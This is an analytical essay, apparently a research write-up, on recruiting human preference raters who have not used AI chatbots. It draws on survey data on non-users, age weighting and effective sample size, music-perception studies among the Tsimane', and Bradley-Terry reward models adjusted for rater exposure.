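NORC's published tables break down chatbot use by education, while Pew's don't. Half of the people with a high school education or less used AI personally, compared with 60% of those with some college and 78% of those with a bachelor's degree or more. Some developers have asked for well-educated raters. DeepMind, for example, required an undergraduate degree for the raters who judged Sparrow. A developer who kept that rule today and also wanted non-users would be choosing from about 22% of graduates.

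Education, income and age are related, so some of these gaps overlap. Ford and Ford (2026) separated them in *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence and Who Resists?*, using a 2025 Census Bureau survey of 7,209 adults. In their data, 70.6% of people whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree used AI, compared with 41.9% of those who had never been to college. When they held age, income, sex, race, remote work and location constant, the gap fell from 29 points to about 15, so about half of education's apparent effect comes from other things that graduates have in common.

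The Census question was about households, so Ford and Ford count a retired person as a user if a grandchild at the same address uses ChatGPT. Their figures are more useful for comparing AI use between groups than for estimating how many individuals have never used it.

### Work

The most detailed figures on use by occupation come from *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* by Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026). They surveyed about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026, and asked those with jobs whether they used generative AI for work. The table shows the five occupations with the highest rates of use and the five with the lowest.

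| Highest use at work | | Lowest use at work | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% | Animal caretakers | 5.3% |
| Information security analysts | 85.4% | Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% |
| Network and systems administrators | 82.4% | Licensed practical and vocational nurses | 10.4% |
| Computer programmers | 81.2% | Painters and paperhangers | 10.4% |
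| Public relations specialists | 80.4% | General maintenance and repair workers | 11.2% |

An occupation needed only 20 respondents to appear in the list. With a sample that small, a figure of 80% could be off by nearly 18 points either way, so the exact order means little. Still, it is clear enough that people who work with information at a screen use AI and that most people who clean, repair, nurse or serve don't.

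Assistants answer many questions about programming and marketing, but the people best able to judge those answers mostly use AI themselves, which makes it hard for an AI developer to recruit qualified non-users. If 81.2% of programmers use AI at work, finding 100 who don't would mean screening more than 530. The real number would be higher, because some of those 100 use a chatbot at home. Statisticians call it overlap when every kind of person in the target population also appears among the people sampled. A sample of non-users easily meets this condition for age, since a third of adults under 30 are non-users, but barely meets it for programmers.

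Occupation is also only a rough guide to a person's total AI use. A cleaner who asks ChatGPT for recipes in the evening counts as a non-user in the table. In May 2026, 45% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but 55% of all adults under 65 used it for other purposes. Choosing low-use occupations would narrow the search, but each candidate would still have to answer screening questions.

Clerical workers look like promising recruits because they use AI less than expected for their jobs. Bick and colleagues compared actual use in each job with the use predicted from estimates of how much AI could help. They predicted that 54% of receptionists would use it, but only 7.6% did. For medical secretaries, predicted use was 61% and actual use was 17%. For bank tellers, the figures were 52% and 18%. Bick and colleagues suggest that limited technical skills, compliance requirements and limits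 on the use of confidential data may explain the gap.

People who don't use chatbots because of rules at work are unusually valuable as raters. Unlike most non-users, a bank teller whose employer forbids AI didn't choose to avoid it, so the teller's tastes are less likely to have been different from a user's to begin with. Workplace bans are still far from random assignment, because people choose their jobs and can use a chatbot at home. A screening survey could easily ask people whether they avoid AI at work because of a rule.

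Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) provides further evidence that employers influence who uses AI. In organisations that have adopted AI, employees whose managers actively support it are 1.7 times as likely to use it several times a week, though managers may be more supportive where AI is more useful. Gallup also found that, where employers provide AI tools, 67% of leaders use AI several times a week, compared with 46% of employees who manage nobody.

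### How fast the group is shrinking

Pew has asked about ChatGPT every year since 2023. The table from Gottfried and colleagues shows the share of each age group that uses it.

| Year | All adults | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18% | 33% | 21% | 13% | 4% |
| 2024 | 23% | 43% | 27% | 17% | 6% |
| 2025 | 34% | 58% | 41% | 25% | 10% |
| 2026 | 44% | 61% | 55% | 37% | 19% |

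Pew changed the wording of its ChatGPT question from *ever used* to *ever use* in 2026, as it did with its general question about chatbots, so the final row probably understates how many people have tried ChatGPT.

The new wording may partly explain why use among people under 30 rose only three points in the last year. More of them had already tried ChatGPT by 2025, so more could have stopped using it. The share who don't use ChatGPT fell fastest among people aged 30 to 49, from 59% to 45% in a year, a drop of nearly a quarter. Among people aged 65 and over, it fell from 90% to 81%, a drop of a tenth.

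Americans who don't use ChatGPT are getting older as a group. People aged 65 and over made up an estimated 27% of them in 2023 and 33% in 2026, assuming that 20% of adults are under 30, 33% are 30 to 49, 24% are 50 to 64 and 23% are older. A developer who recruited non-users at random each year would get a sample that aged much faster than the country and needed heavier weighting each time to match it.

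A more recent series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), covers generative AI of all kinds. Bick, Blandin and Deming put use among adults aged 18 to 64 at 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024, 57.9% in the first quarter of 2026 and 61.8% in the second, when the other 38% were non-users. The last rise, of nearly four points in three months, is the largest in the series so far.

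This series draws its respondents from an online panel, much like Prolific's workers, but its results agree closely with those of Pew's survey, which recruits very differently. Pew's rates for people under 65, weighted by population, average about 56% in February 2026. That is less than two points below this series' figure for the same quarter, even though one survey asks about chatbots and the other about generative AI. Prolific's workers therefore seem to be unusual, and not only because they answer surveys online.

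The latest figures cover only AI use at work. In August 2026, Gallup found that 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Daily use was higher in technology companies (44%) and finance (29%). A developer who accepts occasional users would find far more candidates among employees than one who accepts only people who don't use AI at all.

### Why people stay away

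Pew offered non-users five possible reasons for not using chatbots and asked how much each one mattered. The results appear in Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Why don’t people use chatbots?*

| Reason | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
| Concerned about use of personal information | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to be accurate | 45% | 30% |
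| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% |

People's reasons for not using chatbots may affect both how they rate and whether they take part. Someone who has never felt the need for a chatbot may have no particular views about how chatbots should write. Someone who thinks chatbots get things wrong may mark down any answer that sounds confident. People worried about their personal information may refuse to take part, since a rating study would send their words to an AI company. The non-users who agree to rate are therefore probably less worried about privacy than non-users in general.

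The list doesn't include moral objections, such as concern about jobs, artists or the environment, so Pew's figures can't show how many people avoid chatbots on principle.

Ford and Ford come closer to measuring refusal, using a Census survey question about whether people had actively opted out of using AI. Of the non-users who gave a definite answer, 32.4% said they had. Women were more likely to have opted out than men, and Black and Hispanic people were less likely to have than White people. Age and income made little difference, so weighting non-users by age should not change the share of refusers much.

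This share may well rise as non-users become rarer, because the people who start using chatbots first are presumably those with the fewest objections. Pew's surveys offer some evidence that this has begun. According to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026), non-users fell from 66% of adults in 2024 to 51% in 2026. The 2024 figure consisted of 28% who had heard nothing at all about chatbots and 38% who knew of them but hadn't used one. By 2026, only 13% of adults had heard nothing about chatbots, so at least 38% knew of them but hadn't used one.

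The whole 15-point fall thus matches the fall in the share of people who hadn't heard of chatbots. The share of non-users who knew about chatbots rose from 58% to at least 75%. Individuals will have moved in more complicated ways, with some hearing about chatbots for the first time while others who already knew about them began to use them. The new wording also adds some former users to the 2026 figure.

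Young non-users seem especially likely to have chosen not to use chatbots. At most 15% of non-users under 30 had heard nothing about chatbots, compared with up to 39% of those aged 65 and over. Most people around a 25-year-old non-user use chatbots, and the non-user has probably had many chances to try one.

Two-thirds of non-users (67%) told Pew that they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, including 40% who said "not at all likely". Another 16% said somewhat likely, 5% said very or extremely likely, and 12% weren't sure. If everyone who was at least somewhat likely to start did so, and nobody else did, the "not at all likely" group would make up 51% of the remaining non-users after a year, up from 40%.

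In Bick, Blandin and Deming's series, non-users fell from 48.1% to 38.2% of working-age adults in the year to the second quarter of 2026, a net loss of about a fifth. About a fifth of Pew's non-users say they are at least somewhat likely to start, so the number of non-users could keep falling at this rate for another year without anyone changing their mind.

Some of the other four-fifths may still start using chatbots. People are often poor at predicting what technology they will use, and someone who tells Pew that they will never use a chatbot may start when their office adopts one. Bick and colleagues also found signs that using AI in one part of life leads people to use it in others. People whose circumstances made them more likely to use it at work were also more likely to use it at home.

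### Weighting by age

Suppose a developer recruits 1,000 non-users at random and wants their judgements to represent all US adults. Applying Pew's rates of non-use to the age split above gives the number of non-users in each age group. The developer then weights each person by the number of people the sample should contain in their age group, divided by the number it does contain. The table shows the weights for two target populations, all adults and current chatbot users.

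| Age | Share of all adults | Share of chatbot users | Among 1,000 non-users | Weight to match adults | Weight to match users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 20% | 27% | 133 | 1.50 | 2.04 |
| 30–49 | 33% | 41% | 251 | 1.31 | 1.65 |
| 50–64 | 24% | 21% | 271 | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| 65+ | 23% | 11% | 345 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The rounded age split seems reasonably accurate. Weighting Pew's rates by it gives 49% for all adults, which matches Pew's own figure. In Ford and Ford's data, which the Census Bureau weights to match its population estimates, about 19% of adults are under 30, 35% are 30 to 49, and 47% are 50 or over.

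Weighting has a price, because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted raters who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In both cases the weights add up to 1,000. When the target is all adults, the squared weights add up to about 1,100, so the effective sample size is 1,000² / 1,100, or about 910. When the target is chatbot users, the squared weights add up to about 1,424, and the effective sample size falls to about 700. It is lower because chatbot users are much younger than non-users, so each non-user under 30 needs a weight of 2 and each person over 65 gets a weight of about one third.

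Neither loss of effective sample size is serious. If 1,000 equally weighted raters split evenly between two answers, the margin of error is 3.1 points. It rises to 3.2 points with an effective sample of 910 and to 3.7 with 700. Pollsters routinely accept losses of this size. In Pew's own survey, the 127 people who had heard nothing about AI had an effective sample size of 97.

These calculations assume one judgement per person. Extra comparisons from the same few young people would not fully make up for the loss, because judgements from the same person aren't independent.

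A developer could avoid weighting by age by setting quotas in advance. To match the ages of chatbot users, it would recruit 1,000 non-users, with 271 under 30, 413 aged 30 to 49, 207 aged 50 to 64 and 109 older people. At Pew's rates, that would mean screening about 2,350 people. Reaching the same precision by weighting would take 1,424 raters and mean screening nearly 2,800 people. Quotas therefore require fewer raters and less screening, provided that the developer knows people's ages before screening them. Survey panels and platforms generally have this information.

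Weighting by education reduces the effective sample about as much as weighting by age. In Ford and Ford's data, people with graduate degrees make up about 7% of non-users and 22% of users, so matching users would mean counting each non-user with a graduate degree about three times. Weighting 1,000 non-users by education gives an effective sample of about 870 when matching all adults and 680 when matching users. If education and age were unrelated, weighting by both to match users would leave about 480. Each additional trait shrinks the effective sample further. If a developer also weighted by occupation, a few programmers who don't use chatbots would largely determine how the assistant answers questions about code.

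### What weighting by age leaves out

Weighting by age works if non-users have the same preferences as the people their age whom they represent, but there is little reason to expect this. When the developer gives a 25-year-old non-user a weight of two, it doubles the influence of that person's opinions and of whatever made them avoid chatbots, which two-thirds of people their age use.

Bick and colleagues found that demographic traits explain little of the variation in whether workers use AI. They examined 55,634 cases of a worker doing a particular task and tested what predicted whether the worker used AI for it. The task itself accounted for about 11% of the variation. Adding education, race, sex and age raised this to only 13%, but adding a separate term for each person raised it to 44%. Most of the differences between individuals were therefore among people of similar age, sex, race and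 education. The study covered only workers under 65, so it leaves out the older people for whom age matters most. The separate term for each person also reflects their employer and experience with AI, as well as their attitude. Even so, a developer who matched non-users to users on all four traits would miss most of what distinguishes them.

People who never use AI tend to view it more negatively than people who use it every day. In NORC's survey, 80% of daily users had at least some trust in the information AI gave, compared with 20% of never-users. Of the never-users, 43% had no trust in it at all, and 65% thought AI would make society worse, compared with 31% of daily users.

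Age is a poor proxy for these opinions. Trust was 55% among both people under 30 and those aged 45 to 59, but lower in the age groups just below and just above 45 to 59. In Pew's survey, adults under 30 used chatbots the most and were the most pessimistic, with 48% expecting AI to harm society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. Giving more weight to young non-users could easily make a sample more hostile to AI.

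Suppose that people who trust AI choose a confident answer over a cautious one 60% of the time, and people who don't trust it do so 40% of the time, regardless of age. With NORC's levels of trust, daily users would choose the confident answer 56% of the time and never-users 44%. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on daily users' choices would score the confident answer 0.24 higher than the cautious one, while a model trained on never-users' choices would score it 0.24 lower. If trust were the same at every age, weighting by age would not change this reversal.

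The developer could weight by trust instead, but the effective sample size would fall to about 300. Only 200 of 1,000 never-users would have any real trust in AI, and they would have to represent 80% of the target population.

Weighting by trust might also be a mistake. If using AI builds trust, as NORC suggests, never-users' caution is part of what the developer set out to find, which is preferences unshaped by AI use, and the weighting would remove it. The weighting makes sense only if people avoided AI because they already distrusted it, and NORC's survey can't show whether the distrust or the avoidance came first.

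It would be most useful for a developer to ask non-users why they don't use chatbots before they start rating. The developer could then compare the chatbot responses preferred by people who refuse AI with those preferred by people who haven't learned to use it or aren't allowed to at work. If the groups prefer similar responses, refusal probably matters little to their ratings. Otherwise, the developer could set a quota for refusers, as it would for age.

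## Recruiting where few people have been exposed

Americans who don't use chatbots are becoming a minority with its own attitudes to AI. But in most countries non-users are still the majority, and a developer could recruit raters there. If those raters preferred plainer answers than American users do, the cause might be that they hadn't used AI, or any of the many other differences between the countries. Music researchers faced the same problem when they studied whether people learn to like certain chords, and much of their solution would also work for AI.

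### Chords in the Amazon

Western listeners tend to like consonant combinations of notes, such as C with G, and to dislike dissonant ones, such as C with C sharp. Almost everyone in a rich country has heard Western harmony since birth, so testing more of them can't show whether exposure causes the preference. For *Indifference to dissonance in native Amazonians reveals cultural variation in music perception*, McDermott, Schultz and colleagues (2016) tested the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon whose own music has no harmony. The village in their first study had no electricity and could be reached only by canoe. The researchers compared the villagers with four other groups.

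| Group | People | Contact with Western music | Preference for consonant chords |
|---|---|---|---|
| US musicians | 23 | Lifelong, plus at least two years of playing an instrument | Strongest |
| US non-musicians | 25 | Lifelong | Strong |
| Residents of La Paz, Bolivia's capital | 24 | Some, with radio and television | Modest |
| Residents of San Borja, a rural town | 26 | Some, with radio and television | Modest |
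| Tsimane' villagers | 64 | Very little | None detected |

Participants heard one sound at a time through headphones and said whether they liked it a lot, liked it a little, disliked it a little or disliked it a lot. The experimenter recorded each answer without hearing the sound. The Tsimane' rated consonant and dissonant chords as equally pleasant, whether the notes were synthetic or sung.

Villagers who misunderstood the task could have produced the same result. To check for this, McDermott and colleagues also played recordings of laughs and gasps, and every group preferred the laughs by a similar margin. Every group also preferred smooth tones to rough ones (roughness is the harsh flutter of two very close pitches). In a second study, 49 Tsimane' from other villages did much better than chance at hearing when part of a tone was out of tune, yet even the best-performing third showed no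 preference for consonance. So the villagers could hear the difference and express preferences, but they found neither kind of chord more pleasant.

The two middle groups make the result much more informative. If the researchers had compared only Americans with Tsimane' villagers, any difference between the two peoples, such as language, diet or schooling, could have explained the result. People in La Paz and San Borja share a country with the Tsimane' and have heard some Western music, and their preference was weaker than the Americans' but stronger than the villagers'. Americans who played instruments also had a stronger preference than Americans who didn't, which differences between countries can't explain. But wealth and schooling probably increase across the groups in much the same order as exposure to Western music, and people who like harmony may be more likely to take up an instrument.

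### Objections and later studies

Bowling, Hoeschele and colleagues (2017), in *The Nature and Nurture of Musical Consonance*, rejected the conclusion that familiarity with Western music explains the preference for consonance. Lahdelma sets out their objections in *Is the perception of consonance and dissonance universal* (2019). The study of the Tsimane' had left out the octave, the most consonant interval, and people from different cultures may use a four-point scale differently. The Tsimane' had also preferred C with G to C with C sharp, as Westerners do.

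McPherson, Dolan and colleagues (2020) addressed the point about the octave in *Perceptual fusion of musical notes by native Amazonians suggests universal representations*. They included the octave and still found no preference for consonance among the Tsimane'. With synthetic notes, the difference in ratings between consonant and dissonant intervals was 1.21 standard deviations for 28 people in Boston and 0.10 for 31 Tsimane'. Both groups were more likely to mistake two consonant notes for a single sound than two dissonant ones, so they evidently heard consonance in a similar way.

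The preference for C with G also has another explanation. In McDermott and colleagues' second study, the Tsimane' liked pairs of notes better the further apart they were, with a correlation of 0.94 for synthetic notes. C and C sharp are as close as two notes on a piano can be, and they also sound rough. The objection about the scale is harder to dismiss, though the groups' similar ratings of laughs and gasps count against it.

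*Music perception*, a short reply to the 2016 study, points out that five populations are too few for strong conclusions about causes, a problem that better sounds and scales can't solve. Testing another hundred people in each group wouldn't help much. A trait unrelated to exposure would put the five groups in the same order as exposure does only once in 120 times by chance. But wealth and schooling are closely connected with exposure, so they could easily produce the same order.

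Changes in the villages have since allowed a closer test. Mara, where the team had worked before, got solar panels and a mobile phone signal between 2019 and 2021. In *Preferences for consonance are evident in Indigenous Amazonians*, McPherson-McNato, Undurraga and colleagues (2025) scored 107 Tsimane' villagers from 0 to 16 on their contact with the outside world, using 16 questions about such things as trips to town, schooling, Spanish, phones and hymns. They then split the villagers at the middle score.

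The half with more contact had a small preference for consonance, while the researchers detected none in the half with less. Another 26 Tsimane' who had moved to San Borja had even higher scores and a clearer preference. All these people are Tsimane', so differences between peoples can't explain the pattern, but those who moved to town may have differed from their neighbors before they left.

The direct comparison between the two halves is weak, however. If contact made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one found would arise by chance 31% of the time for two-note intervals and 60% of the time for chords. The halves did differ clearly in how much they preferred tones with the regular frequency pattern of an ordinary musical note over tones without it. But the researchers couldn't separate music from other kinds of contact, because splitting the villagers by the economic questions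 alone gave much the same result as splitting them by the music-related ones.

### The same design for AI

A developer could copy most of this design. It would recruit several groups with different levels of AI use, including at least two in the same country, and show them all the same pairs of answers. In some pairs, one answer would be obviously better, for example because the other answered a different question. These pairs would serve the same purpose as the laughs and gasps, because a group that failed to pick the better answer would have misunderstood the task. Raters would also say whether two answers differed in layout, since someone who hasn't noticed the headings can't have chosen an answer because of them.

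Paired comparisons avoid part of the problem with rating scales, because raters don't have to decide what counts as liking something "a little". The developer should also measure each person's exposure, as the 2025 study did, instead of relying on where they live. The music researchers asked about contact in general because they doubted that people could accurately report how much Western music they had heard. The developer could ask about chatbots directly, since people can say whether they have used one, even if they forget some details.

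### Where non-users are the majority

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026. Of the 147 economies it covers, only the United Arab Emirates and Singapore had more users than non-users. In 121, at least 70% of people were non-users. The table shows selected economies. The South Africa figure comes from IT-Online's report on the same data.

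| Place | Used generative AI |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% |
| Singapore | 63.4% |
| Norway | 48.6% |
| United Kingdom | 42.2% |
| South Korea | 37.1% |
| United States | 31.3% |
| South Africa | 23.1% |
| Global North (broadly, richer countries) | 27.5% |
| Global South (broadly, poorer countries) | 15.4% |
| World | 17.8% |

The American figure looks too low. In the same quarter, Bick, Blandin and Deming's survey found that 57.9% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI, which is 1.85 times Microsoft's estimate. Microsoft bases its estimates on activity on its own platforms rather than a survey, and adjusts for differences in devices, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026), which republishes an earlier round of the estimates, warns that coverage is limited in Russia, Iran and parts of China.

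The estimates are therefore better for ranking countries than for counting users, but only a very large error would overturn the main result. If every figure were too low by the same factor as the American one, about 28% of people in the Global South and 43% in South Africa would use AI, so non-users would still be the majority in both. Italy, however, at 30.2% in Microsoft's estimates, would have a majority of users.

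The share of non-users is also falling more slowly in poorer countries. From the first half of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, it fell from 86.9% to 84.6% of the working-age population in the Global South, a drop of less than 3%, compared with 6% in the Global North. Some countries are changing much faster, though. The share of people using AI grew by about a third in Thailand, Japan, Mongolia, Iran and Laos over the same period.

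### Who could take part

Screening for non-users would be far easier in a population like that of the Global South. By Microsoft's estimate, a developer would have to screen about 1,180 randomly chosen people to find 1,000 non-users, compared with 48,000 people like those in the PRISM-X panel. False claims of non-use would also matter much less. If 20% of AI users lied to get into the study, they would make up 3.5% of the people admitted, rather than the 90% expected at the panel's rate of non-use.

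Non-users in these countries are also fairly typical of the people around them. The difference between non-users' average preference and the whole population's is

share of people who use AI × (users' average − non-users' average)

In the running example, users pick a formatted answer 69% of the time and non-users 50%. Where 15.4% of people use AI, non-users would differ from the whole population by only 3 points. In the United States, where Pew found that 49% of adults use chatbots, the difference would be 9 points. Leaving out users therefore introduces little error for a developer who wants to represent a low-adoption country, but it is much less useful for one who wants to represent Americans.

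These advantages largely disappear if the developer recruits online. The PRISM-X panel was international but had hardly any non-users, probably because paid online studies in any country attract people who are comfortable with technology.

Microsoft's figures on access point the same way.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
| Have electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Use the internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
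| Have digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| Use generative AI | 27.5% | 15.4% |

If everyone who uses AI also has digital skills, 33% of people in the Global South have the skills but don't use AI, compared with 43% in the Global North. If Microsoft's estimates of AI use are too low everywhere by a factor of 1.85, the two shares are about equal, at 20% and 19%. Recruiting online in poorer countries therefore wouldn't yield more non-users per hundred people, but it would draw on a much larger population. The calculation is rough, because Microsoft counts AI users only among people aged 15 to 64 and took its other figures from different sources.

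About 40% of non-users in the Global South don't use the internet at all. They should have very little ambient exposure, since they don't see AI summaries in search results or read AI-written text online. They may be the closest match today to the raters of early 2022.

Developers would have to work with them in person, as the music researchers did. McPherson-McNato and colleagues needed translators, and they got usable results from 107 of the 145 villagers they enrolled. Most of the others had poor hearing, gave answers outside the allowed options or had to leave to look after children. Preference raters also have to read fairly long answers. Someone could read the answers aloud, but then raters wouldn't see the headings or bullet points. Admitting only fluent readers would exclude many of the people with the least exposure.

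### Why country comparisons mislead

Imagine that raters in Singapore choose formatted answers 60% of the time and raters in South Africa 50%. Microsoft estimates that 63.4% of people use AI in Singapore and 23.1% in South Africa, a difference of 40.3 points. If the raters are typical of their countries, the gap between them is

0.403 × (effect of using AI on one person) + (effect of everything else)

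The developer knows only that the total is 10 points. If using AI makes a person 19 points more likely to choose the formatted answer, exposure accounts for 7.7 of the 10 points. If the effect is 7 points, exposure accounts for 2.8. A larger sample would make the estimate of the total more precise but wouldn't show how much of it comes from exposure.

Raters recruited where few people have used AI may also differ from other raters in schooling, equipment and how much their pay is worth. People learn at school what a well-organised answer looks like. A long answer with a table is easy to read on a laptop but awkward on a small phone, so phone users may prefer plain answers whether or not they have used AI. The same fee is worth more in a poorer country, and may attract people with more education than most or make raters more anxious to give the answers they think the developer wants.

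Raters also have local ideas of good writing. The Tsimane' liked wide intervals and consistently preferred some song excerpts to others. *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition*, a review, describes high similarity between Western and Japanese listeners' judgements of consonance but low similarity between Western and Indian listeners'. Classical music in northern India uses harsh intervals more freely than Western music does, so the difference may come from exposure to different music. Similarly, someone who has never used a chatbot has spent years reading newspapers, textbooks and official letters, whose conventions vary by country.

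A developer who wants judgements of English answers needs raters who read English well, and in many countries these people have had more schooling and are probably more likely to use AI. Translating the answers lets other people take part but changes what they judge. If a model makes mistakes in the raters' language, they may choose whichever answer has fewer, in which case the developer will learn little about which style they prefer.

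Microsoft's account of the recent growth of AI use in Asia suggests that language also affects who uses it. On one test of general knowledge, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered about 50% of questions correctly in Japanese and 70% in English. On a harder test, GPT-5 scored 87% in Japanese and 85% in English. Microsoft thinks such improvements helped AI use spread in Japan and South Korea. If so, some people had stayed away because the assistants worked badly in their language. Like bank tellers whose employers forbid AI, they weren't avoiding it because they disliked its writing.

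In principle, a developer could measure the effect of exposure by comparing preferences before and after a sudden improvement like this, both in that country and in another where little changed. But the effect on the country's average would be tiny. AI use in South Korea rose by 6.4 percentage points between the second half of 2025 and early 2026. Even if each new user became 19 percentage points more likely to choose a formatted answer, the national average would rise by only 1.2 points. The developer would need about 53,000 independent judgements from each country at each date for an 80% chance of detecting that rise.

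Choosing countries carefully would help more. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Diffusion* that a country's AI use correlates strongly with its GDP, so comparing a high-use country with a low-use one usually means comparing a rich country with a poorer one. Japan is a useful exception because it's rich but ranks 48th for AI use, two places below South Africa. If non-users in Japan and South Africa made similar choices, poverty would be a less likely explanation for a difference between South Africa and Singapore. A poorer country with very high AI use would help too, but every country in Microsoft's top 25 is fairly rich.

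The developer could also recruit only non-users in each country, so that any difference between the groups would mostly reflect factors other than AI use. However, non-users in Singapore are a minority who may have deliberately avoided AI, while in South Africa they are most of the population.

### Data workers

A low national rate of AI use is weak evidence that the people most likely to work as raters there have read little AI writing. Data companies have long hired workers in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines to label text and compare model outputs. Someone in this job may read more chatbot prose than almost any American, even if the people around them have never used a chatbot.

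At the pace of the first PRISM study, a rater reads about 276 answers in a seven-hour day. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day would take four weeks to read that many.

Data workers may also use AI in their own time. The nearest evidence comes from Prolific workers, who do similar tasks but usually not as a full-time job. Almost everyone in the PRISM-X panel had used a language model by 2025, and most of the weekly ChatGPT users in Sehgal and colleagues' records had used it on a study. These workers all came from one platform, so the rates could be quite different at a company that supervises its staff in an office or blocks chatbots on its computers.

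A screening question about using AI assistants could miss exposure through paid work, because a worker who compares AI answers all day may truthfully say that they never use a chatbot. The developer should ask separately whether the person has done paid work with AI output, and for how long. Rating guidelines from a past job can also shape a worker's choices. Someone who has spent a year marking answers down for lacking structure may keep doing so when a new employer asks only which answer they like.

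The influence may also run from the workers to the model. If raters in one country helped train an assistant, its style may partly reflect how people there already wrote. Other people in that country might then like the assistant's answers without ever having used it, and a developer could easily mistake this preference for an effect of exposure.

### Giving people their first chatbot

Low-adoption countries may be more useful for experiments than as a source of raters. The month-long trials could measure only the effect of added exposure. Where most people have never used a chatbot, researchers could recruit non-users, give a randomly chosen half an assistant for several months, and then have everyone compare the same pairs of answers. Both groups would share a country, a language and a school system, so none of these could explain a difference between them.

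The comparison group would also be more likely to stay unexposed. The number of working-age Americans who don't use AI fell by about a fifth in a year. If a fifth of the comparison group started using an assistant during a trial and responded as the exposed half did, a true effect of 5 points would be measured as 4. Researchers would need about 2,440 independent comparisons from each half instead of 1,560. At the slower rate of adoption in the Global South, the reduction in the measured effect would be negligible.

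A developer could apply the measured effect to its own users without adopting the participants' tastes. Suppose using an assistant widens the score gap between a formatted and a plain answer by 0.20. American daily users choose the formatted answer 69 times in 100, which corresponds to a gap of 0.80. Subtracting the effect leaves a gap of 0.60, so an estimate is that they would choose it about 65 times in 100 if they had never used an assistant. This assumes that a first chatbot changes people's tastes by the same amount in both countries, and that several months of use have the same effect as several years. Researchers could check the first assumption by running the trial in two low-adoption countries as different as Japan and South Africa.

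## What a model trained on low-exposure raters would be optimised for

A reward model trained on non-users' choices predicts what non-users like, but a developer who recruits them probably wants to know what its own users would like if AI had never influenced them. These preferences can differ enough to change which answer is preferred, and sometimes the developer would have got a more accurate estimate by asking its users.

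### Three goals

A developer could optimise for the preferences of people who don't use AI assistants, those of current users, or those current users would have if they had never used an assistant. Non-users' preferences matter most for an assistant meant for beginners. A company that mainly wants to keep its customers should look at what they like now.

The worry was that assistants change their users' tastes, and that raters then pass the change on to the next model. Undoing that change would mean recovering the preferences the same raters would have had without assistants. Recruiting non-users instead brings in different people, who may also differ in job, age and temperament.

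In an invented example, 40% of users and 60% of non-users prefer answer A to answer B. When the developer weights the non-users to match users' ages, their figure falls to 55%. In a randomised trial, using an assistant lowers the share choosing A by 5 points, so 45% of users would have chosen A if they had never used one. The table adds the score gaps from the Bradley-Terry formula.

| Whose preference | Choose A | A's score minus B's | Winner |
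|---|---|---|---|
| Non-users | 60% | +0.41 | A |
| Non-users, weighted by age | 55% | +0.20 | A |
| Users, if they had never used AI | 45% | −0.20 | B |
| Users now | 40% | −0.41 | B |

Training on non-users would favor A, which is wrong both for users as they are and for users as they would have been without exposure to AI. Training on ordinary users would have favored B, and its estimate of their preferences without exposure would have been off by 5 points instead of 10. Of the 20-point gap between users and non-users, 5 points come from age, 5 from exposure, and 10 from other differences between people who take up AI and people who don't.

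The result depends on the size of the exposure effect. After weighting, the two groups differ by 15 points. Non-users are the closer guide only if exposure accounts for more than 7.5 of those points, and they pick the right winner only if it accounts for more than 10. No published trial has measured this effect on choices between two answers, so a developer has no good reason to assume it is that large.

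It's also debatable whether unexposed preferences deserve this much deference, since people's preferences before an AI influences them can be worse than their preferences afterwards. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of a therapy chatbot that learns what a man called Charlie wants at the outset and then optimises for it. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later.

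One reply is to aim for what people would want if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls this a partial solution, because it doesn't cover people whose values change for reasons other than correcting a mistake. A growing fondness for bullet points is probably such a change. The earlier taste wasn't mistaken, so more information can't settle whether the old taste or the new one should count.

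### Adding exposure to the reward model

A developer who does want the counterfactual could build exposure into the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(g + x × d))

Here g is the gap between the answers' scores for someone who has never used AI. The rater's exposure, x, runs from 0 for a non-user to 1 for a daily user, and d is the amount by which full exposure changes the gap. The reward model would learn d from features of the answers, so d could be large for a pair that differs in formatting and close to zero for a pair that differs in accuracy. The developer enters each rater's x when training the reward model, then sets x to 0 when using it to train an assistant, which leaves only g.

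Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, used the same method to remove a bias toward long answers. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The researchers fitted a formula with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero. Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking of models and a ranking based on human votes also rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

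Length is much easier to correct for than exposure. Researchers can have the same model write both a long answer and a short one, but they can't get a daily user to judge an answer as someone who has never seen a chatbot would.

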